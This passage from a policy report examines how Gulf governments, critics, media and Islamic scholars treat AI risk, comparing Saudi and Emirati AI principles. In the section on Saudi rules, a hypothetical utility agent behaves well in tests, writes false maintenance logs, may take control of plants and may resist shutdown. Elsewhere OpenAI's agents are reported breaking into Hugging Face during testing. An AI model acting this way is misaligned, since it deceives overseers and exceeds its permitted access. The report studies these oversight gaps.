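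It is also less universal than official speeches suggest. In *Reforms or deforms* (2025), a study of labour reform, Emiratis reported anxiety about shrinking benefits and being pushed from secure public jobs into precarious private ones. Some feared that the government now did more for foreigners than for them. These Emiratis did not take talk of economic growth to mean that their own lives would improve. Their doubts are about who will benefit from the new economy, and AI could easily add to them. Arafeh cites an estimate that 47% of work activities in the UAE are at risk of automation.

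### Critics abroad

Most organised criticism of Gulf AI programmes comes from exiles and foreign organisations, and most of it concerns surveillance. SMEX describes Oyoon, a Dubai police programme that set out to connect 300,000 cameras to software that recognises faces and number plates. SMEX warns that AI will make it cheaper to watch dissidents, and cites the Emirati human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor and the Saudi activist Loujain al-Hathloul, whose phones were targeted with Pegasus spyware before their arrests.

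The same priorities were visible in December 2024, when Saudi Arabia hosted the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. The forum promoted responsible AI through a Riyadh declaration, while critics pointed to the kingdom's use of spyware against activists. One panel included statements from the families of detained activists. According to SMEX, the UN's video of the panel disappeared from its online archive soon afterwards, and human rights groups condemned the removal. SMEX describes the removal as part of a culture of censorship but does not establish who took the video down or why.

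The episode shows that a UN event could bring domestic criticism into Riyadh, if only for an afternoon. The people who used the opportunity talked about prisoners and spyware. This was reasonable, since their relatives were in prison at the time and no AI system in the Gulf is known to have escaped human control.

Rights groups seldom discuss loss of control, the risk that governments and everyone else will have too little control over AI. A deeper reason is that they fear governments will use AI to control people too much. In discussing MGX's investment in Stargate, for example, SMEX worries that Gulf shareholders could influence how OpenAI trains its models, such as by making them avoid political subjects. A safety campaigner would ask whether MGX was using its influence to demand better testing.

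The two concerns could lead to some of the same remedies, such as independent audits and a duty to report accidents. Toukan comes closest to connecting them. Her article is mainly about authoritarianism, but she adds, in part of one sentence, that the unpredictability of emerging AI systems may call for rules stricter than general guidance. Arafeh, at a research centre in Beirut, writes about inequality between Arab countries, lost jobs and military power, and does not mention loss of control.

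### Kuwait, jobs and other people's models

Kuwait is the hardest case for rentier theory to explain. The great majority of its employed citizens work for the government, but until 2024 it had the region's most combative parliament. Its members did more than ask for higher salaries. In December 2008 the government cancelled a $17 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical after they attacked the deal, and Kuwait later paid Dow more than $2 billion in damages. Public jobs evidently don't silence people who have an elected body to speak through. Supporters of the emir's decision to suspend parliament would reply that such criticism can be ruinous.

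Kuwait's members of parliament had no large AI programme to question, so we can't tell from Kuwait whether a Gulf parliament would have debated catastrophic AI risk.

Citizens elsewhere have also organised, as Moritz's research and Hertog's work on outsiders show, and al-Zamil criticised economic policy for a decade before his arrest. But jobs, wages and the price of national assets affect people directly. If citizens ever challenge their own country's AI programme, they will more likely be prompted by graduate unemployment than by the risk of extinction.

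A simpler explanation than oil is that American and Chinese companies build the most dangerous models, so Gulf experts may regard the risk as somebody else's responsibility. This is partly right, and it would explain why foreign critics, who don't depend on Gulf ministries, also talk about surveillance instead of catastrophic risk. But Gulf governments do run the cameras in Dubai and the AI systems in their own ministries. If the location of the frontier companies were the main obstacle, independent groups inside the Gulf would be questioning those systems openly, but people in Beirut, Brussels and London do most of that work. Gulf experts will also have less reason to see the risk as somebody else's responsibility if OpenAI starts running its strongest models in Abu Dhabi.

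## What do Gulf governments' own AI principles count as a risk?

Gulf governments mostly treat bias, leaked data, unreliable systems and cyberattacks as the risks of AI, but their documents also mention losing control of it. "Loss of human control" is one of the risks that Saudi Arabia wants organisations across the kingdom to check for, so a journalist asking about Humain's agents could quote SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority. In 2022, the UAE published a line about shutting down harmful AI. The documents cover irreversible harm much less, and the Saudi scoring system can give it the same grade as the risks of a memo-drafting tool.

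### Five documents compared

AI ethics principles are official statements of how organisations should build and use AI, and most have no legal force. The table compares the main Saudi and Emirati texts. It leaves out Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and the Gulf Cooperation Council's joint guide because the evidence on them is more general. The Saudi rows are based on lawyers' summaries, which may omit details.

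| Document | Binding? | How it grades risk | Loss of human control | Deceptive or self-improving AI | Mass-casualty misuse | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi AI ethics principles (SDAIA, 2023) | No | Four levels, up to "unacceptable" | People should stay in control of choices | AI should avoid deception | Not named | Ban on developing "unacceptable" systems |
| Saudi risk framework (SDAIA, 2026) | Guidance | Likelihood times impact, 1 to 16 | Named | Unexpected new abilities mentioned | Cyberattacks named, weapons not | One of the options for treating a risk |
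| Dubai AI principles (Smart Dubai, 2019) | Only where an agency adopts them | No grades | AI should be controllable | No deception; a plan for more intelligent AI | Not named | Not named |
| UAE AI ethics guidelines (AI Office, 2022) | No | By how much a decision matters | Control and override | No deception; self-improvement not treated as a risk | Malicious misuse in general | Possible in "the most extreme cases" |
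| UAE AI charter (AI Office, 2024) | No | No grades | Human oversight, to correct errors and bias | Not named | Not named | Encourages removal of risky systems |

Extinction appears in none of the Emirati texts, nor in the lawyers' accounts of the Saudi ones.

### The Saudi risk levels

The final text of SDAIA's ethics principles dates from September 2023. It has no legal force and SDAIA can't make anyone follow it, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the country has no law specifically about AI and has not announced plans for one. Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* therefore overstates the principles' status when it calls them the country's first legal framework for AI.

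The principles sort AI systems into four levels. Organisations whose systems pose little or no risk need not follow them, although SDAIA recommends it. Limited-risk systems must comply. High-risk systems must also undergo conformity assessments beforehand and afterwards to check that they meet the requirements, according to Lexis Middle East's *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved* (2023). Nobody may develop a system with unacceptable risk, a level that covers harm to people's safety, livelihood or rights. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* gives the exploitation of children and danger to lives as examples. SDAIA also dropped an exception from an earlier version, which LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0* takes as a sign that the authority wants ethics to underpin every project.

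The 2026 national AI risk management framework is far more detailed. SDAIA published it in April, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, and announced it publicly on 14 July, according to LexisNexis (2026). It covers every government body and private organisation in the kingdom, including those that use large language models. According to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, SDAIA justified the framework partly by saying that AI risks can emerge unexpectedly and be hard to explain or reproduce. Safety researchers worry about advanced AI for much the same reasons.

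SDAIA lists seven categories of risk. Four of them are bias and other unfair harm, privacy and security, misinformation, and social and environmental damage. A fifth, harmful use, includes disinformation, spying, fraud and cyberattacks. The sixth, "human-machine interaction", includes loss of human control and relying on a system too much. The last, safety and limitations, covers systems that act in unintended ways and dangers from several systems working together.

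The Saudi categories closely match those of the AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SDAIA reviewed foreign frameworks before writing its own, so it may well have used the catalogue. The repository has separate entries for weapons that cause mass harm and for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Gowling WLG's summary of the Saudi categories includes neither, though the original document might.

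### An autonomous agent under the Saudi rules

Suppose the hypothetical utility whose AI agent ran the power grid and desalination plants is in Saudi Arabia, and its managers follow SDAIA's documents conscientiously.

The managers begin with the 2023 principles. The agent controls a city's drinking water, so it can't belong in the two lower levels. "High risk" seems to fit, and the utility arranges the conformity assessments. But an agent that could cut off the water might also endanger lives, which would make it "unacceptable" and forbid its development. The choice depends on whether the managers believe the agent will cause harm, and they presumably don't, since they are buying it. SDAIA supplies self-assessment tools, so an organisation can do much of the judging itself, and a utility that trusts its agent will choose "high risk". A misaligned system that behaves well during tests would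 encourage that choice.

The managers then apply the 2026 framework. First they describe the agent and set out how much it may do alone and where a person must check its work. This is useful because it would make the utility think harder about the permissions it grants. Next they list the risks. They have to consider loss of human control because it is on SDAIA's list.

The method goes wrong in the scoring. The managers rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 4 and multiply the two numbers. If they give loss of control the highest impact rating, "catastrophic", its score depends on how likely they think it is.

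| Estimated chance per year | Likelihood score | Score with catastrophic impact | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1 | 4 | Medium |
| 1–10% | 2 | 8 | High |
| 10–50% | 3 | 12 | High |
| 50% or more | 4 | 16 | Catastrophic |

An agent with a 0.9% chance each year of taking control of the plants would score 4, a medium risk, although over ten years that adds up to about a one in twelve chance. A near-certain nuisance with low impact also scores 4. SDAIA's own worked example is a language model that helps officials draft memos and meeting summaries, with a person reviewing everything it writes. All eight risks in that example are also rated medium. The danger reaches the top level only when the chance of a catastrophe within a year is at least 50%.

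Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, or a little over 1% a year, which would just qualify as "high". But his estimate covers AI as a whole, while the framework makes each organisation assess its own system. If a hundred organisations each accepted a small chance of disaster, none of them would have to calculate the combined risk.

Multiplying scores like this is common in corporate risk management, so the weakness isn't unique to Saudi Arabia. The method works tolerably well for fraud or system failures, where a company can learn from last year's losses, but badly for rare disasters. Under the framework, likelihood ratings depend partly on whether similar problems have happened before, and there is no precedent for an AI system taking over a city's water supply. SDAIA's definition of risk includes uncertainty about how a model will behave, but the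 score multiplies only likelihood and severity. Engineers who couldn't say whether the yearly chance was 0.1% or 5% would have to pick one, and picking 5% instead of 0.1% would move the risk from medium to high.

The word "catastrophic" is also broader here than in debates about extinction. SDAIA applies it to threats to public safety, the loss of basic rights and large leaks of sensitive data. A leak of a hospital's patient records could therefore get the same impact score as an AI agent cutting off water to millions of people. But raters must also consider how quickly people can repair the damage, which should push loss of control towards the top of the scale.

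The utility decides how to respond to a "medium" score. It can redesign, restrict or stop the agent, add safeguards, or pass some of the risk to an insurer. It can also accept the risk if the danger is within agreed limits and someone reviews it regularly. Managers then monitor performance and error rates and report incidents. But if they relied on the agent's own false maintenance logs, they would find nothing wrong.

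SDAIA keeps stopping the system as an option throughout, but it doesn't set performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. A utility could comply without checking that its agent would shut down when ordered. Requiring one shutdown test would protect the city more than the whole scoring exercise. Saudi officials may yet address agents more directly, since the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* has a section defining agents.

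### The UAE and Dubai

The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a set of non-binding guidelines from the office of the minister for AI, contains the most explicit Emirati statements about control. It says that AI systems should stay controllable throughout their working lives, "to the extent permitted by technology", and that designated people should be able to override systems that significantly affect lives. It also says that AI systems should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans", that humanity should keep the power to govern itself, and that nobody should delegate decisions about lethal force to AI.

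Some of this language has a history in AI safety. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the letter calling for a pause in AI development, published the Asilomar principles. They contain very similar lines about safety throughout a system's "operational lifetime", an arms race in autonomous weapons, and "corner-cutting on safety standards". The phrase about hurting, destroying and deceiving people closely follows a 2018 report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which the Emirati bibliography lists. The Asilomar principles also include one on catastrophic or existential risks and another on AI that improves itself. Neither is in the Emirati guidelines, which mention self-improvement only in their definition of AI, as an ordinary ability like reasoning or learning. If Emirati officials did borrow from the Asilomar principles, they kept the practical advice without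 the concern that made it urgent to many of the people who wrote it.

The guidelines' only sentence on shutdown follows a recommendation to train parents, nurses, social workers and governments to detect the influence of AI that plays on people's emotions. It seems to have been written with manipulative chatbots in mind. But its wording covers any harmful system, so a critic could quote it when asking who can turn off an AI agent at the Abu Dhabi campus.

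The guidelines' scope is a bigger weakness. They apply only to AI that makes or informs "significant decisions", which are those that could greatly affect a person or society, such as making an employee redundant or deciding whether a defendant is guilty. Especially serious decisions, such as the verdict, call for an outside audit. This scope covers the agent at the desalination plants well enough. But a new Falcon model that the Technology Innovation Institute was still testing would arguably fall outside it, because the model would not be making decisions about anyone. Models can do harm at that stage too, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

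The national guidelines grew partly out of work in Dubai. In 2019 the emirate's digital agency, then called Smart Dubai, adopted principles under the headings of ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. *Dubai, United Arab Emirates* (Song, 2023), a case study for a United Nations smart-cities programme, lists them. One of the "humanity" principles was to plan for a future in which AI becomes increasingly intelligent. This is the closest any of the five documents comes to the concerns of people like Hubinger.

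Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* comes with guidelines that expand only on the "ethics" heading, which covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. Dubai's transport authority made the toolkit compulsory for its own AI systems and assessed 15 projects with it. Song reports that staff found ethical shortcomings they had overlooked. Other agencies assessed a school finder, a customs risk engine and a hospital tool that detects when emergency patients are getting worse. When the national government issued its own guidelines three years later, it kept Dubai's line about deception and dropped the one about a plan for more intelligent AI.

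*The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is shorter and vaguer. One of its twelve principles is "peaceful coexistence with AI", but it consists of one sentence about progress, security and rights, and doesn't discuss control. The government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), published two months later, has a section called "safety" that is mostly about cybersecurity. Under the heading of equity, it mentions the free release of Falcon as a contribution to the world's AI community. An open release may well serve equity, but the government doesn't mention that it can't be reversed.

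### Soft rules in all six states

Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, compared the national AI strategies that all six Gulf states published between 2018 and 2024. (The same three academics wrote the study of Gulf training programmes.) They coded the strategies for themes and measured which words stood out in each. Their main finding was that governments relied on "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles instead of binding rules. They warned that this could lead to "ethicswashing", in which a government makes high-minded statements but enforces little.

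This finding applies to Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman as well as to the two larger spenders, but it concerns the legal form of the rules and doesn't establish which dangers each state recognises. Albous and colleagues coded the "problems" in each document, but they used the word for challenges that lead a government to adopt AI, such as the need to diversify its economy, so AI is usually the remedy. The study also stops at January 2025, before the Saudi risk framework, which is more specific than a typical set of principles but still fits the "soft" label.

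The AI principles that the Digital Cooperation Organization published in 2025 give some idea of the risks that officials in the smaller Gulf states have in view. Every Gulf state except the UAE belongs to this intergovernmental body, which is based in Riyadh. DCO (2025) describes the risks as bias, discrimination, systems that people can't explain, and threats to privacy and cybersecurity. But the organization also has members outside the Gulf, so its list is a weak guide to what officials in Doha or Muscat would write themselves.

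### Are security services exempt?

Arab Center Washington DC alleges that Gulf frameworks exempt security uses from their rules on responsible AI. If so, the rules wouldn't cover some of the systems that could do the most harm, such as military software that recommends targets or AI agents that an intelligence agency uses for hacking.

The documents' wording supports this less clearly than one might expect. The UAE's 2022 guidelines apply to both the public and private sectors and include a limit on surveillance. Their examples include a border force that uses facial recognition and a border camera that misreads the tics of a traveller with Tourette syndrome. The Arab Center itself says the Saudi principles generally prohibit AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. Riyadh's municipality has nonetheless installed more than 1,600 AI-powered cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe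 or irregular behavior".

The cameras are better evidence for the Arab Center's broader point than for a formal exemption, because a security agency doesn't need an exemption from rules that nobody can enforce. European governments have protected their security services too. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion is at least written into the law, where people can read it and object to it. In the Gulf, it is hard to tell whether the Emirati line against delegating lethal force to AI has ever changed what an army or a police force bought.

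### The case for flexible rules

Gulf officials have reasonable arguments for keeping the rules light. AI changes quickly, and a binding test written in 2023 would hardly have applied to the AI agents of 2026. Gowling WLG argues that SDAIA made its framework easier to update by leaving out fixed benchmarks. The Emirati government calls its 2022 guidelines a "living document" and says it drafted them with regard for companies' need to innovate and protect their intellectual property. Albous and colleagues accept that soft rules can speed up innovation and let a country adapt its approach to local conditions.

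Governments elsewhere have relied on soft rules too. SDAIA's *AI Ethics* guide for executives (2024) counts more than 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, most of them non-binding. Apolitical's *AI ethics and Dubai*, written from within Dubai's programme, said there was "no clear path to hard(er) regulation" because the city, like almost everywhere else, was at an early stage. In July 2026, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator issued an expressly non-binding guide to AI adoption for technology companies, which states that existing laws still apply.

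These arguments are sound for biased hiring software or a chatbot that gives bad advice, where a regulator can learn from the first bad case. Waiting for a first case is much riskier when the danger is loss of control. Binding rules wouldn't automatically be better, because researchers still don't know how to test reliably for a model that hides its intentions, and a poor test required by law could give false comfort. But even without a reliable test, a government could require operators to report serious incidents, rehearse shutdowns and limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. The 2026 framework already advises Saudi organisations to do most of this.

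### From official lists to the press

Official definitions of AI risk could shape public debate by influencing which worries journalists and scholars consider respectable. SDAIA's guide for executives lists bias, discrimination and human rights violations as concerns about AI. It also warns companies about reputational damage, lawsuits and falls in market value. A business reporter who learned about AI risk from this guide would know what to ask about a biased loan system but might not think to ask about an AI agent that resists shutdown.

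Okaz's report on the Saudi risk framework is the clearest case of an official list losing items before it reached readers. The newspaper listed seven types of risk: privacy, cybersecurity, fairness, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and social and environmental harm. These differ from the seven categories in Gowling WLG's account and look much more like SDAIA's ethical principles with the word "risk" in front. The list omits harmful use and loss of human control, so Okaz's readers learned that the framework existed but not that it mentioned losing control of AI. The report closely resembles an official announcement, so SDAIA's press office may have made the change, rather than the newsroom.

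Two smaller examples show how writers can turn towards the official subjects. Cities Today introduced Smart Dubai's work by asking whether people might lose the ability to understand and control a super-intelligent machine. It then called such technology too far off and moved on to ethics and Dubai's guidelines. In Aletihad's *Responsible innovation at heart of UAE's AI Charter, says academic expert* (2024), a professor of electrical engineering at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi commented on the new charter. The headline presents him as endorsing the government's theme. That is normal for an article about a launch, and we can't tell from it what he would say if asked about loss of control.

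None of this proves that the official lists influenced anyone. Journalists in countries with quite different rules also write mostly about bias, privacy and jobs, and Gulf officials may have taken their lists from the same international discussion that reporters follow. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare coverage before and after a government published its list, or ask editors how they chose their subjects. In September 2026, newspapers printed warnings of extinction, a risk that no Gulf government had listed, which is evidence against a strong effect.

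The documents could make domestic criticism easier. Arab Center Washington DC suggests that campaigners hold Gulf states to their own published principles on surveillance, and the same approach would work for safety. A Saudi columnist who asked how Humain had scored the risk of "loss of human control" would be quoting a government authority, which is about as safe a way to raise the subject as there is. SDAIA announced the framework two months before Firas Trabulsi's September column on AI agents, so he could have quoted it there.

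## How do Islamic scholars and institutions in the Gulf speak about AI?

Religious officials and scholars in the Gulf mostly describe AI as a blessing that people should use well. They worry about false religious rulings, faked videos, harm to human dignity and mental laziness, and they rarely mention that AI might kill large numbers of people. Hardly any evidence supports the idea that faith keeps the region calm about catastrophe. The scholars' concepts can justify alarm as easily as calm, but the people who apply them to AI in public mostly work for institutions that governments fund or supervise.

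### Who speaks with religious authority

Gulf governments largely decide which scholars the public hears, even though Sunni Islam has no pope. In principle, a scholar's authority comes from learning, and a fatwa, an opinion on Islamic law, is not binding.

The Saudi king appoints the Council of Senior Scholars, and a 2010 royal decree restricted public fatwas to its members. A ministry supervises the mosques. The Muslim World League, which Saudi Arabia founded in Mecca in 1962 and has largely funded, speaks to Muslims abroad. Its head, Mohammed al-Issa, is a former Saudi justice minister.

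The Emirati arrangement is stricter on paper. *Federal Law No. 3 of 2024 on the UAE Council for Fatwa* places the council under the head of the Presidential Court, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who also controls the owner of The National. Everyone in the country must follow the council's "public fatwas", which deal with new events that affect political, economic or social stability. Anyone who publicly casts doubt on the council's fatwas, or issues a public fatwa of their own, faces a fine of 10,000 to 200,000 dirhams (about $2,700 to $54,000).

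A scholar in Sharjah could be fined for publishing the conclusion that Islamic law forbids training an AI system whose makers think it might kill everyone. UAE law defines a fatwa as a religious opinion on any public or private matter, which would cover AI because it affects the economy. Prosecutors may act only if the council's chairman asks them to in writing. The council could issue the same ruling itself, and because its duties include "proactive" fatwas, it could do so before a disaster happens.

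Qatar's religious affairs ministry runs the country's mosques. A separate research centre in Doha does academic work on Islamic ethics. It is part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which belongs to a foundation that the ruling family set up. Many Shia in the Gulf look instead to senior clerics in Iraq or Iran. Shia are probably a majority of Bahrain's citizens and are a minority in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

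### A resolution and a charter

The most authoritative religious text on AI comes from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of experts in Islamic jurisprudence (*fiqh*) under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, the association of Muslim-majority states. The academy discussed AI in Doha in May 2025. Qatar's prime minister was the session's patron and the country's religious affairs minister gave the welcoming speech, according to the academy's announcement, *Doha Hosts 26th Session of International Islamic Fiqh Academy* (2025).

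In *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the academy ruled that people may develop and use AI by default, on six conditions. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful. It must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult religion, violate privacy and other rights, or threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation. Users must also be honest and open about it.

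The jurists mentioned neither mass death nor loss of control, but two of their conditions would cover both, since an AI that killed millions would have failed to prevent harm. The conditions are harder to apply beforehand, because the academy didn't specify how likely a harm must be before the permission lapses, or who should judge. Permitting AI by default also leaves critics to prove the danger, whereas Sam Altman put the burden of proof on the builders when he spoke at the UN Security Council. The only specific question on which the academy requested further research was whether AI can have legal personality.

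Before ruling, the jurists reviewed the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. ICESCO, an educational and cultural organisation of Muslim-majority states, launched it with SDAIA in September 2024, and 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). The two texts are connected because ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, chaired the committee that drafted the decisions of the academy's AI session, according to ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on AI Ethics* (2025).

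ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), an outline for education ministers, covers the risks of AI more fully than the resolution does. Its main principles include "precautionary prudence", which means introducing AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm. It also lists human control over AI systems and compensation for those whom AI harms. But the outline opens with the fear that the Islamic world will receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030. (A later passage describes the 2% as a share of the AI market and notes that the estimate is several years old.) The outline draws on the Asilomar principles, as the UAE's guidelines may also do, but both documents omit the principles' warning about catastrophic and existential risks.

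SDAIA helped finalise the charter and signed an agreement to put it into practice, according to ICESCO's December 2025 announcement. The follow-up includes an index, launched in Baku, that rates countries' "readiness and progress in AI adoption", according to Leaders MENA. If the index mainly measures those things, a government could improve its rating by buying more AI, regardless of what it did about human control.

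### Chatbots, fake videos and Friday sermons

Much of the scholars' writing on AI is about their own profession. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Fatwa (Islamic Legal Opinion) Issuance*, Al-Ḥarbi (2025) examined whether AI is qualified to issue fatwas and what rules should govern its use. Three months later Al-Shehri (2025), also at Umm al-Qura University in Mecca, published a study of AI in fatwas and legal research. An August 2025 conference in Cairo was about training competent muftis (scholars who issue fatwas) in the age of AI. GDN Online reported that the UAE Council for Fatwa sent a delegation. Khalifa al-Dhaheri (2025) gave a speech there, which an Emirati university later published.

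Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, has banned relying on AI alone to interpret the Quran because of the risk of conjecture and error, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*. In Dar al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, the person asking for a ruling admits to turning to such apps often. The danger here is far smaller than human extinction, but the mistake is the same, since the believer hands a serious judgement to a system that sounds competent and that nobody can hold responsible.

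Friday sermons bring the subject to ordinary worshippers, and governments choose the words or at least the theme. According to Okaz, the Saudi minister of Islamic affairs told preachers across the kingdom to devote their sermons of 25 July 2025 to gratitude for God's blessings, including AI. He supplied a Quranic verse about God placing everything in the heavens and on earth at people's service. He also told them to warn against using AI for lies, slander and forgery, including faked images, audio and video. The title of one sermon from that Friday, Ahmad al-Buali's *Artificial Intelligence between the Blessing of Empowerment and the Trial of Deviation* (2025), reflects both the gratitude and the warning.

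*The Blessing of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a sermon given in the UAE on 5 December, begins with the verse that God "taught man what he did not know", which presents AI as another piece of knowledge from God. The state authority that prepares Emirati sermons had invited the public to suggest topics that spring, in *Proposed Titles for Friday Sermons* (2025), so a resident could have proposed one on AI that escapes human control. In October, the authority's chairman told Gulf religious affairs ministers that AI was a reality they must embrace "with a balanced vision", Aletihad reported.

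Kuwaiti coverage was similarly practical. Laila al-Shafie (2025), who edits Al-Anba's weekly religion page, reported a law professor's view that Kuwaiti charities can benefit from AI if their supervisors apply ethical rules.

### Warnings about the future of humanity

Two senior figures have gone further. In April 2026 Mohammed al-Issa addressed a conference in Fez with more than 2,000 participants. Arab News' *Muslim World League chief calls for ethical framework governing AI* (2026) reports that he wanted clear ethical standards before AI is developed further, strict limits on its use in critical decisions, and humans to keep final authority. Taken literally, the first demand is close to the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. But the danger he described was that misuse of AI in matters of religion, race and culture could cause hatred and conflict.

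Al-Issa added that AI has no awareness or will of its own, so nobody should treat it as an autonomous entity. This view is useful because it means a company can't blame its machine, but it could also mislead people into thinking that loss of control is impossible. OpenAI's agents didn't need awareness to break into Hugging Face during a test, only a goal and a software flaw.

The gravest warning came from Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo, Sunni Islam's most famous seat of learning. He is not a Gulf scholar, but he chairs the Muslim Council of Elders in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 he told a UN delegation that AI without ethical controls could empty minds of their ability to think and create, which "threatens the future of all humanity". He asked what would become of people if a few held this technology and controlled the fate of nations, and who would control its development.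 The Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al-Khaleej reported his remarks in its miscellany pages, in *Sheikh of al-Azhar* (2026).

That council brought religious leaders and technology experts together in Geneva two weeks later. Participants spoke about dignity, responsibility, transparency and trust, and a Hindu leader argued that people must remain responsible for decisions about human dignity and freedom. The account in Al Bayan's *Muslim Council of Elders Brings Together Religious Leaders and Technology Pioneers in Geneva* (2026) comes from the Emirati state news agency, which may have left out gloomier remarks.

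| Text or event | Worries named | Human control | Mass death or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh Charter, in ICESCO's outline | Falling behind, exclusion, loss of identity, unintended harm | A principle of governance | Not named |
| Fiqh Academy resolution, 2025 | Insults to religion, loss of privacy, dishonesty, threats to security | Not named | Not named |
| Al-Issa in Fez, 2026 | Division, hatred, conflict | Final authority must be human | Not named |
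| Al-Tayeb in Cairo, 2026 | Lazy minds, stolen work, rule by a few, loss of dignity | Asks who will control AI's development | A threat to humanity's future, but not through killing |
| Council of Elders in Geneva, 2026 | Loss of dignity and trust | Some decisions must stay human | Not named |

Nothing in the table comes from the Saudi Council of Senior Scholars, so it is an incomplete record of official religious opinion. The most recent event, the Muslim World League's "AI for All: Faith, Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence", took place in New York on 24 September 2026, a day after the Security Council's session on AI. Arab News ran *Muslim World League hosts New York event on 'AI for all'* (2026) under Saudi news, whereas Gulf editors had mostly put the extinction warnings under technology.

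A religious institution can discuss human extinction openly. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's long note on AI from January 2025, acknowledges that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself, though it too is mostly about dignity, work and truth.

### Ideas that support both caution and calm

Muslim scholars have several concepts that bear on a danger like this one. None of them settles the matter.

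Stewardship is the belief that God made human beings His deputies on earth (*khalifa* means deputy or successor). Al-Buali opens his sermon with this belief and adds that the deputy's task is to develop the earth, which can encourage people to build. But when God announces the appointment in the Quran, the angels object that humans will spread corruption and shed blood, so the passage raises the possibility that they will abuse the role. A deputy also has no right to hand the post to someone else. A preacher could base a strong sermon against superintelligence on that point alone, and Fawzia Rashid's complaint that AI developers want to rival God is close to this argument.

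*Maslaha*, or public interest, is the good that a ruling should serve. A minister can appeal to it when he argues that AI will cure diseases and employ graduates after the oil runs out. A critic can reply that these benefits would be lost if AI killed everyone. Both can use *maslaha* as a standard, but they still have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

Jurists have thought harder about probability when discussing how to prevent harm. A well-known maxim puts averting harm ahead of gaining benefits, which seems to favor slowing down, but jurists also asked how reliably an act leads to harm. Al-Qarafi, a jurist in thirteenth-century Egypt, gave two examples on which scholars agreed. Digging a well in a public road is forbidden because somebody will probably fall in, while planting grapes is allowed even though somebody might turn them into wine. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster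 at 1% might compare advanced AI to the vineyard, but the wine would ruin only a few drinkers. Neither example covers a harm that is unlikely but would ruin everyone, and Saudi Arabia's risk framework has the same gap. Muftis routinely weigh harm against benefit on a smaller scale. Yousef bin Saeed, in a paper on digital fatwas published on a Saudi government site, tells them to do so before deciding whether to answer a question.

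Islamic tradition supports taking precautions while trusting in God's decree, the idea that outsiders most often mistake for fatalism. Believers who think God has determined everything may feel little need to worry about AI development in California, but a famous story about the caliph Umar supports avoiding danger. When he turned back from Syria because of a plague, a companion asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree. Umar replied that he was fleeing from God's decree to God's decree. In a saying attributed to the Prophet, a man asks whether he should leave his camel loose and trust in God, and the Prophet tells him to tie it up first.

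The Quran teaches that only God knows when the Hour, the end of the world, will come, so a believer can reasonably doubt that a company will bring it about. This is a reason for calm about extinction in the strict sense, but not about a disaster that kills half of humanity. The Quran itself tells of several peoples whom God destroyed long before the Hour. In another saying, the Prophet advises anyone holding a palm seedling when the Hour arrives to plant it if he can. Even certainty about the end therefore wouldn't excuse a person from ordinary duties, which presumably include testing a power plant's software.

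### Muslim ethicists in Qatar

Academic ethicists have applied these ideas to AI more carefully than the official bodies have, and some of the best-known work comes from Doha. Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar at Qatar University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023) that Muslims can understand public interest in two ways. One reading equates it with welfare, and can justify building AI infrastructure to produce as much benefit as possible. The other is based on duties, and allows a Muslim to reject some uses of AI however large the benefits. Elmahjub wants global AI ethics to make room for both. The duty-based reading would suit someone who thinks that no benefit could justify risking other people's lives, although Elmahjub wrote the article in response to concerns about autonomy, privacy, fairness and transparency.

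Mohammed Ghaly, a professor at the centre for Islamic ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, wrote *What Makes Work 'Good' in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2024). One of his starting points is that the Islamic tradition treats work as good for people in itself, apart from the wage. This is a problem even for the hopeful view of superintelligence, in which machines do everything and nobody has to work. It also gives a firmer basis for the common worry about dependence on AI than most speeches do. However, the article is about how people should live with AI rather than whether they will survive it.

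Ethicists elsewhere also write far more about fairness and work than about extinction, so these choices are not peculiarly Islamic. Elmahjub's article contains most of the concepts a scholar in Doha would need to write about loss of control.

### Does religion explain the silence?

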